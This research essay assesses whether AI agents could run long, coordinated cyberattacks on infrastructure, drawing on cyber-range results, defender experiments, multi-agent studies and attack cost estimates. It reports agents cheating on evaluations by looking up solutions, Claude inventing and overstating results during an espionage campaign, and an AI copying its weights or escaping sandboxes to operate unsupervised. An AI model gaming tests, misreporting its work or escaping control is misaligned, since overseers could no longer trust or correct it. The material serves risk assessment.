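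AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the test set. The model itself may take more or less time. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of expert work, an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes would imply a 50% rate at about 50 minutes and almost no chance of success at 20 hours. The failure rate may not be constant, though. A model that recovers well from its mistakes should do better than this on long tasks, and one that gradually loses track should do worse.

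In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. The horizon would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. The second estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

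AISI compared this with results from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of AISI's tasks, although both organisations tested models from many of the same companies.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and doubling its 16 minutes every 4.7 months would give about 40 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend, but Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at every task in the set that takes an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on all but one of these tasks, and solved that one too once AISI lifted the token limit.

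These results are near the top of what the task set can measure. The set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. When a model solves all of them, researchers can't tell where its reliability would start to fall. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the measure usable but understates what the models can do.

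The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. If those tasks take experts half as long as AISI thinks, the models' horizons are shorter too. An error of that size would matter less for the trend than it seems, because it is only one doubling.

A more basic limitation is that even an eight-hour task in this set is a single, self-contained problem. It may require persistence and several changes of approach, but it doesn't require a model to move through a network, using information from one computer to reach the next.

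### The two UK cyber ranges

AISI built its cyber ranges to test this. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's office network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial network. In both, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven that failed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

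In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The later models come from its December report.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
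| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing them all would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. A small gain in reliability per step would therefore be enough to double the number of complete runs. The difference between the two versions' results could also be luck. If the versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine about 18% of the time.

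The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss, because the early version of the model got stuck in the IT part, but in three attempts the newer version got past it and reached the end. Getting stuck partway matters in a long operation because a model can't use what it knows about pumps if it never reaches them.

The ranges also support the idea that a long operation requires more than the ability to do its separate tasks. In May, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest self-contained tasks every time, but it failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts, even with a token budget 40 times as large. Some drop was to be expected because the range is longer than any of those tasks, but length probably doesn't explain all of it, since the failure rate rose from zero at 12 hours to 40% at 20.

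### Later models and a harder network

Zero Energy, the hardened network that the two Astra models solved, is a better test of whether models can choose what to do next, because it had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

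The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models received one objective and no other help. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, they worked much as researchers do, testing their own theories about the network, piecing together findings from different computers, and making new tools or fixing broken ones. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. These abilities are close to what a long operation requires, including noticing and recovering from errors, which the models did when they fixed broken tools.

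The runs also took a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, so it typically worked for almost two days without human help. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took five hours and 18 minutes. All 11 runs finished, so the models must have been able to keep track of the task for more than a few hours.

Even so, AISI acknowledges that Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. Its computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. AISI had also left one Windows protection off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The mistake weakens the result as evidence that the models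 can break into a network more than as evidence of their persistence, because they still had to do many hours of research afterwards.

Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cybersecurity, found more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at every simulated network attack task, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for the older model. An operation that needed five independent successes at that rate would work about 4% of the time.

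Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with its perfect record on Zero Energy. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's configuration mistake may also have helped the model. These models have improved much more at getting through a network than at avoiding detection.

Some runs may also succeed because the agent cheated. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A willingness to take shortcuts might help in a real attack, where there are no rules to break, but some shortcuts exist only in tests. In one experiment with a commercial training network, an agent seemed to have captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers counted only 14 after finding that it had looked up published solutions.

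### What happens when someone defends the network

That experiment, reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), is the best direct test so far of how defenders affect an attack's success. The researchers first ran an AI attacker against undefended networks, where it achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives. They then added AI defenders that could strengthen the network, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. They report that this cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%.

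These two ranges don't compare like with like. The 41% is the attacker's average over eight networks, and only two of the eight ever had a defender. It is more informative to look at those two, where the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to capture as many flags as it could:

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 computers | Flags captured, 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
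| A defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender that covered the whole network stopped the attacker completely, but one that covered a single computer made little difference. The attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, more than the 55% that the paper gives as its upper limit. In one case on the larger network, the paper also counts a third of the flags as protected by such a defender, but the attacker captured 20 flags, as many as it had with no defence, and had never reached the other ten.

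The defenders had large advantages. They knew the network's layout and held the administrators' passwords, which is realistic because a company should know its own systems better than an intruder does. In a second set of tests, on professional training networks, they also had a 30-minute head start. On one of these networks, the defenders reduced the number of computers the attacker took from all 16 to none. On another, they reduced the number by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its undefended pace.

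The complete victories also had a drawback that the scores don't reflect. On the 30-computer network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable, which counts as a perfect defence in a test. A water company that did the same would cut itself off from its own systems, much as Colonial Pipeline did when it disconnected systems as a precaution. If the attacker only wants the service to stop, this kind of defence may cause the outage itself.

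A one-hour test also can't show much about a long operation. The defenders had to hold out for 60 minutes against an attacker that had usually just arrived. They didn't have to stay alert for six months or find an intruder who was already inside when they started. The attacker, Opus 4.6, was also much weaker than today's models. It never finished The Last Ones, and during long sessions it sometimes stopped until a person told it to continue.

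Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect better models to help attack and defence equally because both sides can use them, but this holds only if defenders do use them. When the researchers had a smaller model defend one professional network, the attacker took 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender. Small utilities with little money for security are likely to have a similarly weak AI defender or none.

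The earlier calculation shows why even an imperfect defence matters to a long operation. An attacker with a 95% success rate and one retry per step completes 32 steps 92% of the time if failures go unnoticed. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each failure and ending the operation, the same attacker's completion rate falls to 79%. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 43%.

### What goes wrong on larger networks

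In AISI's ranges, the model also doesn't have to break into the network. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested both breaking in and spreading through a network. They first measured how many of 110 known flaws in 15 real web applications each of six AI systems could find and exploit from outside. They then measured how far each system could spread from a starting point in eight simulated company networks with 156 computers. Some of these networks had security software, decoys, or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

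The best system, GPT-5.5, exploited 16.1% of the flaws in the web applications and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. The other five systems completed between 5.7% and 15.0% of those network tasks. These scores are much lower than one might expect from AISI's ranges, particularly as GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones three times in ten.

The first figure understates the systems' ability to get in, because an attacker doesn't need to find every flaw. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. Not every flaw gives an intruder a way in, but one that does may be enough, even if the attacker misses 84% of the flaws.

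The second figure is more relevant to long operations. When the researchers looked into the reasons for it, they found that the systems had spent much of their effort on computers with no exploitable weakness. Of the 156 computers, 113 were distractions and only 43 were on a route through a network. The systems often failed to rank the computers by how useful they were likely to be, as an experienced attacker would have done.

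The AI systems also failed to use the access they had gained. After taking over a computer that held information about the rest of the network, they often didn't search it properly and so missed the route onward. They may have been able to carry out each step separately, but they didn't recognise what they needed to know for the next one.

Liu and colleagues then gave the systems hints, the most generous of which included the network's layout and its specific weaknesses. GPT-5.5's score inside the networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Not knowing where to look therefore explains some of its failures, but it still failed at more than half the tasks when it had been told, so part of the difficulty must have been in carrying out the tasks.

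GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the tasks on an average attempt and 43.9% when given three attempts at each. If it had had the same 31.7% chance at every task, three independent attempts would have solved 68%, so many of its failures were on tasks that it could rarely or never do. Its approach varied between attempts, and so did its results. On one computer, it failed with a standard tool in one attempt and succeeded in another by writing its own. The systems also kept setting off the decoys and leaving warnings in the logs, which in a real network would have given defenders several chances to detect the attack.

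Length reduced success in the web applications too. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. On average, each extra interaction cut its chances of finding a flaw by about a quarter.

These scores probably understate what AI can do now. Each run was limited to two hours, and to 150 steps for a web application or 500 for a network. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours for Zero Energy, and higher limits generally raise scores. GPT-5.5 is also several models behind. AISI's account of the Astra models suggests improvement on the failures the researchers described, such as poor priorities and missed information. Nobody has published AgentCyberRange results for those models, so the size of the improvement isn't clear.

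### From hours to months

The longest unattended operations in these tests lasted about two days, but the 2015 attack took six months to prepare. One person working full time for six months works about 1,040 hours. Suppose the leading models' time horizon was 12 hours in May 2026. This is a guess, because AISI has no tasks longer than that. The time horizon would then need to double about 6.4 times to reach 1,040 hours, which would take until late 2028 at 4.7 months per doubling, or until the second half of 2030 at 8 months. A team of ten would have worked ten times as many hours, which adds 16 months to the first date and more than two years to the second.

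AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and the recent models were ahead of it. More importantly, hours of expert work may be the wrong measure, because much of a six-month operation may consist of waiting for access to a system or for the right moment. The network changes in the meantime, so what the attacker learned in the first month may be wrong by the fifth. No published test requires a model to return to a network after weeks and work out which of its notes are still true.

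On the other hand, an AI system might avoid some of the difficulties of a long operation by working fast enough that it doesn't need six months. If an intruder has a 1% chance of being noticed each day, its chance of staying hidden for 180 days is about 16%. An agent that did the same work in two days would have a 98% chance, if its daily risk were the same. However, the agents in these tests were noisy, and working faster may make them noisier.

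How much this matters depends on who is attacking. The AI-assisted intrusion into the Mexican government bodies lasted about three months, and a person directed it throughout. An attacker who checks on a model once a day needs it to work sensibly for only a day, and the best models now seem able to do that on a network that no one is actively defending. The attacker can keep track of the goal, drop unproductive lines of work and decide when to stop.

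An experienced group can check on its AI every day, so it loses little if the AI can't run an operation alone. An amateur can check as often but may not be able to tell whether the model is making progress, and so depends much more on the model's judgement. An unsupervised AI system depends entirely on its own judgement. Remaining weaknesses in setting priorities and avoiding detection still limit amateurs and unsupervised systems, although Zero Energy suggests that the weakness in setting priorities is shrinking quickly.

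## How does a coordinated attack differ from one long task?

AISI's cyber ranges give a model one network and one goal, and every attempt starts afresh. When Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten, AISI counted the range as completed, and the seven failures had no consequence beyond the computing time they used. Time horizons also describe single tasks. Neither measure shows whether a model could do many such tasks at once and succeed at all of them.

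GovAI expects the blackout in its scenario to require attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, which would have to be coordinated. The parts of such an attack differ, so success at one site is weak evidence of success at the next. They also have to take effect at nearly the same time. If operators restore one site before another fails, the attackers have caused two small outages instead of one large blackout. Getting caught at one site can also expose the rest of the attack, because defenders there can warn the other sites.

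If one of fifty coordinated operations goes wrong, the attacker has to repair it while keeping the other 49 ready and hidden. Someone with one long task can usually stop, fix what went wrong and carry on, though a long task can also have a deadline, and a defender may end it at the first mistake.

### How the odds combine

Suppose an attack consists of n independent tasks, each with chance p of succeeding. If every task has to succeed, the attacker's chance of success is pⁿ. If any k of them are enough, it is the binomial probability of at least k successes in n tasks.

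| Chance for each task | All of 10 | All of 50 | At least 5 of 10 | At least 25 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | 83% | 94% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of its tasks would look very capable in most tests, but it would complete all the steps of a fifty-task attack only about once in 200 tries. Raising its success rate to 99% would make it more than 100 times as likely to complete them all, so an attacker who needs every task to succeed would gain more from those last few percentage points than from all the earlier progress.

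If an attack needs only half its tasks to succeed, an attacker with a 90% chance per task almost always succeeds overall, and one with a 30% chance per task still has a 15% chance with ten tasks. Adding more tasks makes luck matter less, which helps an attacker who usually succeeds at each task and hurts one who usually fails. Going from ten tasks to fifty lowers the overall chance from 15% to 0.2% at 30% per task, but raises it at 60% per task.

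Which column applies depends on the service under attack. A network with a lot of spare capacity might lose half of the targeted sites without its customers noticing, while a fragile one might fail after losing a few, as the accidental blackout of 2003 suggests.

Ordinary test results are also too imprecise for this calculation. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in 20. The difference between 78% and 99.9% is modest for a single task. If fifty comparable tasks all had to succeed, the overall chance of success would be about four in a million at 78% per task and 95% at 99.9% per task.

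### When failures are shared

All these figures assume that each task succeeds or fails independently. That assumption is probably wrong for AI agents, since fifty of them may be copies of one model with the same weaknesses.

Shared failures help an attacker who needs every task to succeed, but hurt one who needs only some of them to. In the extreme case, all the tasks succeed or fail together. If each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all fifty succeed is also 90%, compared with 0.5% if they were independent. But the chance that at least half of ten succeed falls from over 99.9% to 90%.

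An average can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all fifty tasks fail, and that otherwise each task independently has a 99% chance of success. Someone who tested the tasks separately would measure a success rate of about 89%. If they assumed that all failures were independent, they would calculate a 0.3% chance of completing all fifty tasks, although the actual chance is 54%.

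People working separately tend to make the same mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A later study found the same pattern with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

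Using models from several companies only partly prevents shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Shared errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

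### Why retries help less once defenders are alerted

When nobody is watching, retries help an attacker complete many separate tasks, just as they help with the steps of one long task. An attacker who has fifty tasks and succeeds at each 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of completing them all without retries, and a 61% chance if each failure can be retried once.

If the first failure alerts the defenders, so that a second try works only 30% of the time, the success rate per task is 93% and the chance of completing all fifty is 2.7%. The attacker then loses nearly all the benefit of being able to retry.

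An attack with many parts is very likely to give defenders something to notice, because any part that fails can alert them. If an attack has fifty independent tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails on the first try is 99.5%. Even if each task has a 99% chance of success, it is 39%. Attacking every target at once gives defenders less time to pass on a warning, but it leaves the attacker no time to retry failed tasks.

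Current AI tools seem poorly suited to a coordinated attack. In November 2026, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, and said that such tools gain speed at the expense of stealth, leaving traces that are easy to notice (Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). A thief may not mind if the victim finds those traces a day later, but if an attacker has 49 other operations still under way, a day could be long enough for defenders to find the rest.

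Only the final effect has to be simultaneous, so attackers could gain access to sites gradually and retry as they go. The Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure that CSIS described look like this kind of preparation. But attackers may lose access to some sites before they use it. If defenders have a 1% chance each week of discovering any given intrusion, fewer than 40 of 50 intrusions will remain on average after six months. The number would be lower if finding one led defenders to search for the others.

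### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-documented case of AI agents attacking many organisations at once is still the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, handling several targets in parallel and keeping the information about each one separate.

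Besides choosing the targets, people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from studying a network to breaking into it, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The operators' role looks very small, but it would grow if all the operations had to happen at once. If each target counted as a separate campaign, the operators made between 120 and 180 decisions. At ten minutes each, that is 20 to 30 hours of work, which one person could do over a few weeks. But if fifty operations needed a decision at the same moment, one person would need more than eight hours to make them all, so the attacker would have to hire more people or let the AI decide.

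Letting the AI decide would have been risky in this campaign. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result carefully, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False reports do more harm in a coordinated attack than in spying. A spy who receives an invented password loses a few minutes, but a coordinated attacker relies on reports about each site to decide when to begin. If each report that a site is ready has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that fifty such reports are all true is 0.5%.

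Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. All the operations depended on one company's model, which made it a single point of failure. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned the accounts as it found them.

Outside researchers were less impressed by the campaign than Anthropic was. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group said he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". The article noted that the group had used existing tools that defenders could already detect, and asked whether people working in the usual way might have broken into more organisations.

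According to The Stack, the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second (Anthropic).

Tentler's objection was reasonable in 2025 but is much weaker now that the Astra models have worked unattended for many hours on a hardened network. Even if LeCun's accusation were fair, it would not show that any of the figures were wrong. The objection about the success rate is the strongest. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the AI's share of the work, and an AI can do most of the work in an operation that mostly fails.

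Later attacks may have gone better for the attackers. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). But five is a small sample, and the authorities are more likely to hear about attacks that succeed than ones that fail.

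### Why spying on many organisations is easier

If Anthropic's "handful" meant five, the attackers succeeded against one target in six. At that rate, a group attacking 30 independent targets would have a 99.6% chance of getting into at least one, which could be enough to steal something. It would have less than a one in 30,000 chance of getting into at least 15, so a simultaneous disruption that needed that many sites would almost certainly fail.

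Spies can also take their time. A stolen document is usually still useful if the next theft happens two months later, and if one agency is too hard to break into, another may hold similar information. Anthropic found signs that this group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, so the group had little reason to finish every intrusion at the same time.

Extortion is similar, because each victim decides separately whether to pay. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. Failing against one of them needn't have reduced what the others might pay.

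Disruption is harder than espionage partly because victims notice it sooner. A successful spy may stay hidden for months, but when a power station stops, its operators know at once and begin to repair it, while their colleagues elsewhere begin to look for intruders. Reports of AI-assisted espionage against a growing number of organisations are therefore poor evidence that anyone is close to causing a coordinated blackout. One example is the Russian-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations that CyberScoop described in September 2026.

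### How well teams of AI agents work together

Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that orchestration, meaning how attackers organise the AI's work, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and technical skill no longer does. Most public measurements of how well AI agents work together come from software development. In those tests, agents do fairly well when the work divides into separate pieces, but much worse when the pieces have to fit together.

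Early in 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of working code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents worked well in parallel while each had a different failed test to fix. The next step, compiling the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), was one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one. They made progress again only after Carlini found a way to divide the task for them.

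Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents for about a week to build a web browser (Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). When all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks. Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of these problems, although Lin wrote that coordination "remains a hard problem".

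Microsoft researchers had more success without a hierarchy. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch. The agents chose their own tasks and shared their findings, and in the largest team some specialised in combining other agents' work without anyone telling them to. Across five programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128. On one program, it rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128, but only to 55% with 1,024.

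These results seem to conflict over whether a team needs leaders. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its 1,902 runs with teams of up to 16 agents, naming one agent as coordinator brought no reliable improvement. These coordinators had little more than the title, unlike Cursor's planners, which had a different job from its workers.

Destefanis and Aste also found that as teams grew, the number of direct messages at first rose almost as fast as the number of possible pairs of agents, but levelled off in the largest teams as agents switched to messaging everyone at once. Communication may therefore slow large teams of AI agents less than it slows large human organisations.

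It is harder to make the parts of a task fit together when different agents do them. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents related changes to make to the same program. The leading models succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent making both changes. The agents sent vague or late messages, failed to do what they had told each other they would do, and misjudged what their partner was doing.

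Those were 2025 models, but much newer ones have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested pairs of agents that each knew only their own half of the work.

| Test | Agents in the team | One agent | Team | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | 2 | About 50% | 25% | Both changes work |
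| Mediratta and colleagues, clashing changes | 2 | 62% | 16% | Both changes work |
| Mediratta and colleagues, complementary changes | 2 | 86% | 57% | Both changes work |
| Zhan and colleagues, five programs | 128 | 19% | 29% | Share of tests passed |
| Zhan and colleagues, one program | 1,024 | 34% | 55% | Share of tests passed |

Teams did better than single agents when the scoring gave credit for partial success, and worse when everything had to work. The scoring is only part of the explanation, because the tests with two agents used changes that were likely to conflict, and Zhan's larger teams could do far more work in the same six hours. But the distinction matters for an attack, because partial success is useful to an attacker who needs only some of the sites, but not to one who needs all of them.

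Mediratta and colleagues also show that a task can fail even when each part succeeds. When agents worked in parallel on changes that clashed, 58% of the failures were cases where each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Letting the agents exchange messages raised the success rate from 16% to between 20% and 32%, depending on the method. Having them work one after the other raised it to 54%, but agents can't do that when their actions must happen at the same time.

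Destefanis and Aste saw a similar failure when they split an eight-step calculation among eight agents. The agents had to agree whether to round the numbers at every step or only at the end. They discussed this in all ten runs but never settled it, because no single agent was responsible for the decision. All ten runs failed.

These tests may exaggerate the difficulty for an attacker whose operations are separate. Intruders at two unrelated sites aren't editing the same file, so their work is more like the first part of Carlini's project, when each agent had its own test to fix. The tests with two agents are more relevant to an attack whose effects have to combine, such as one that sets off a cascading blackout and then keeps the power off.

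In other ways, software projects are much easier than an attack. Nobody was trying to stop these agents, and they could undo their mistakes. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests the agents used to check their work, and warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem if those tests weren't nearly perfect. An attacker has no such test for whether fifty operations will work together at real sites.

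## Do compute and access to models limit an attacker?

A group with a motive and a plan could still fail because it lacked the computing power or couldn't get a model good enough for the work. Carlini's 16 agents cost just under $20,000 to run for two weeks, and an attacker running fifty operations at once would have to pay for all of them. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its best model to the public.

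### Training a model and running one

Training a leading model takes weeks or months of computing in large data centres, which only some companies and states can afford. Running the finished model takes far less computing. An attacker who uses an existing model pays only to run it, so the cost of training does not limit how many people can use such models.

An attacker can pay a developer per token to use its model, or download an open-weight model and run it on rented or private hardware. The amount of hardware needed for the second option depends on the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.5 terabytes, which would just about fit on eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company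 Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*) and would fit on one such chip. Many criminal groups could afford that hardware.

An AI system acting alone has a harder problem because it also needs somewhere to run. While it runs on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. To carry on elsewhere, it would need a copy of its own parameters and enough hardware, which it would have to pay for or take over from somebody else. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but a closed model's parameters are stored on servers that its developer guards. AISI has built tests for two of the abilities involved. RepliBench tests for early signs that models can replicate themselves, and SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out of the isolated environments meant to contain them.

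### What more tokens buy

Researchers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a test, partly to save money. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because most models lost track of the task or failed to recover from a mistake long before they reached it. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests by AISI and Irregular in which recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

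Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt, 48 times the budget for 30%.

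The token cap also affects estimates of time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Money is therefore a poor substitute for a good model, since an attacker with an old model gets less for each extra dollar.

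Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program and seeing whether it crashes. AISI suspects they help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, and they made little difference on a test of medical answers. They would probably also help less with parts of an attack on infrastructure, because an agent can't rehearse on a live plant without risking discovery and may not learn for weeks whether it has understood the plant correctly.

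### What a run costs

At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. In an offline experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of a popular web browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

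Some of these figures leave out failed attempts. Irregular prefers cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for anything to work, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

A longer operation costs more because it uses more tokens. AISI found that the tokens a task needs rise nearly in proportion to the time it would take a person, from millions for an hour of expert work to billions for a week. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives several models' prices for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range. The table extends those prices to longer work, assuming that a week of expert work takes 1 billion tokens, the bottom of AISI's range.

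| Work | Tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run on a cyber range | 100 million | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| A week of expert work | 1 billion | $850 | $460 | $12 |
| Six months of expert work | 26 billion | $22,000 | $12,000 | $310 |
| Six months of work at each of 100 sites | 2.6 trillion | $2.2 million | $1.2 million | $31,000 |

Only the top row contains published prices, and none of these models could do the work in the bottom two rows. DeepSeek V4-Pro is very cheap, but it completed less of The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never a leading model for cyber tasks. The estimates also leave out failed attempts. If only one attempt in ten worked, the Opus figure for 100 sites would rise to $22 million.

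Even so, the table roughly shows who would find the cost a barrier. RAND allows an OC1 amateur $1,000 for an operation, which would pay for 11 range runs at the Opus price but not for six months of work. An OC3 criminal group, with $1 million, could easily afford a long operation against one organisation. Attacking a hundred would cost $2.2 million, which is more than the group's budget but about half the ransom Colonial Pipeline paid. A state with an OC4 budget of $10 million could afford that, and even the $22 million version would be trivial for an OC5 operation.

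### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic responded to Mythos Preview's hacking ability by choosing who could use it. In April 2026 it offered the model to members of a programme for defenders, which *Project Glasswing* describes. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had anything as capable.

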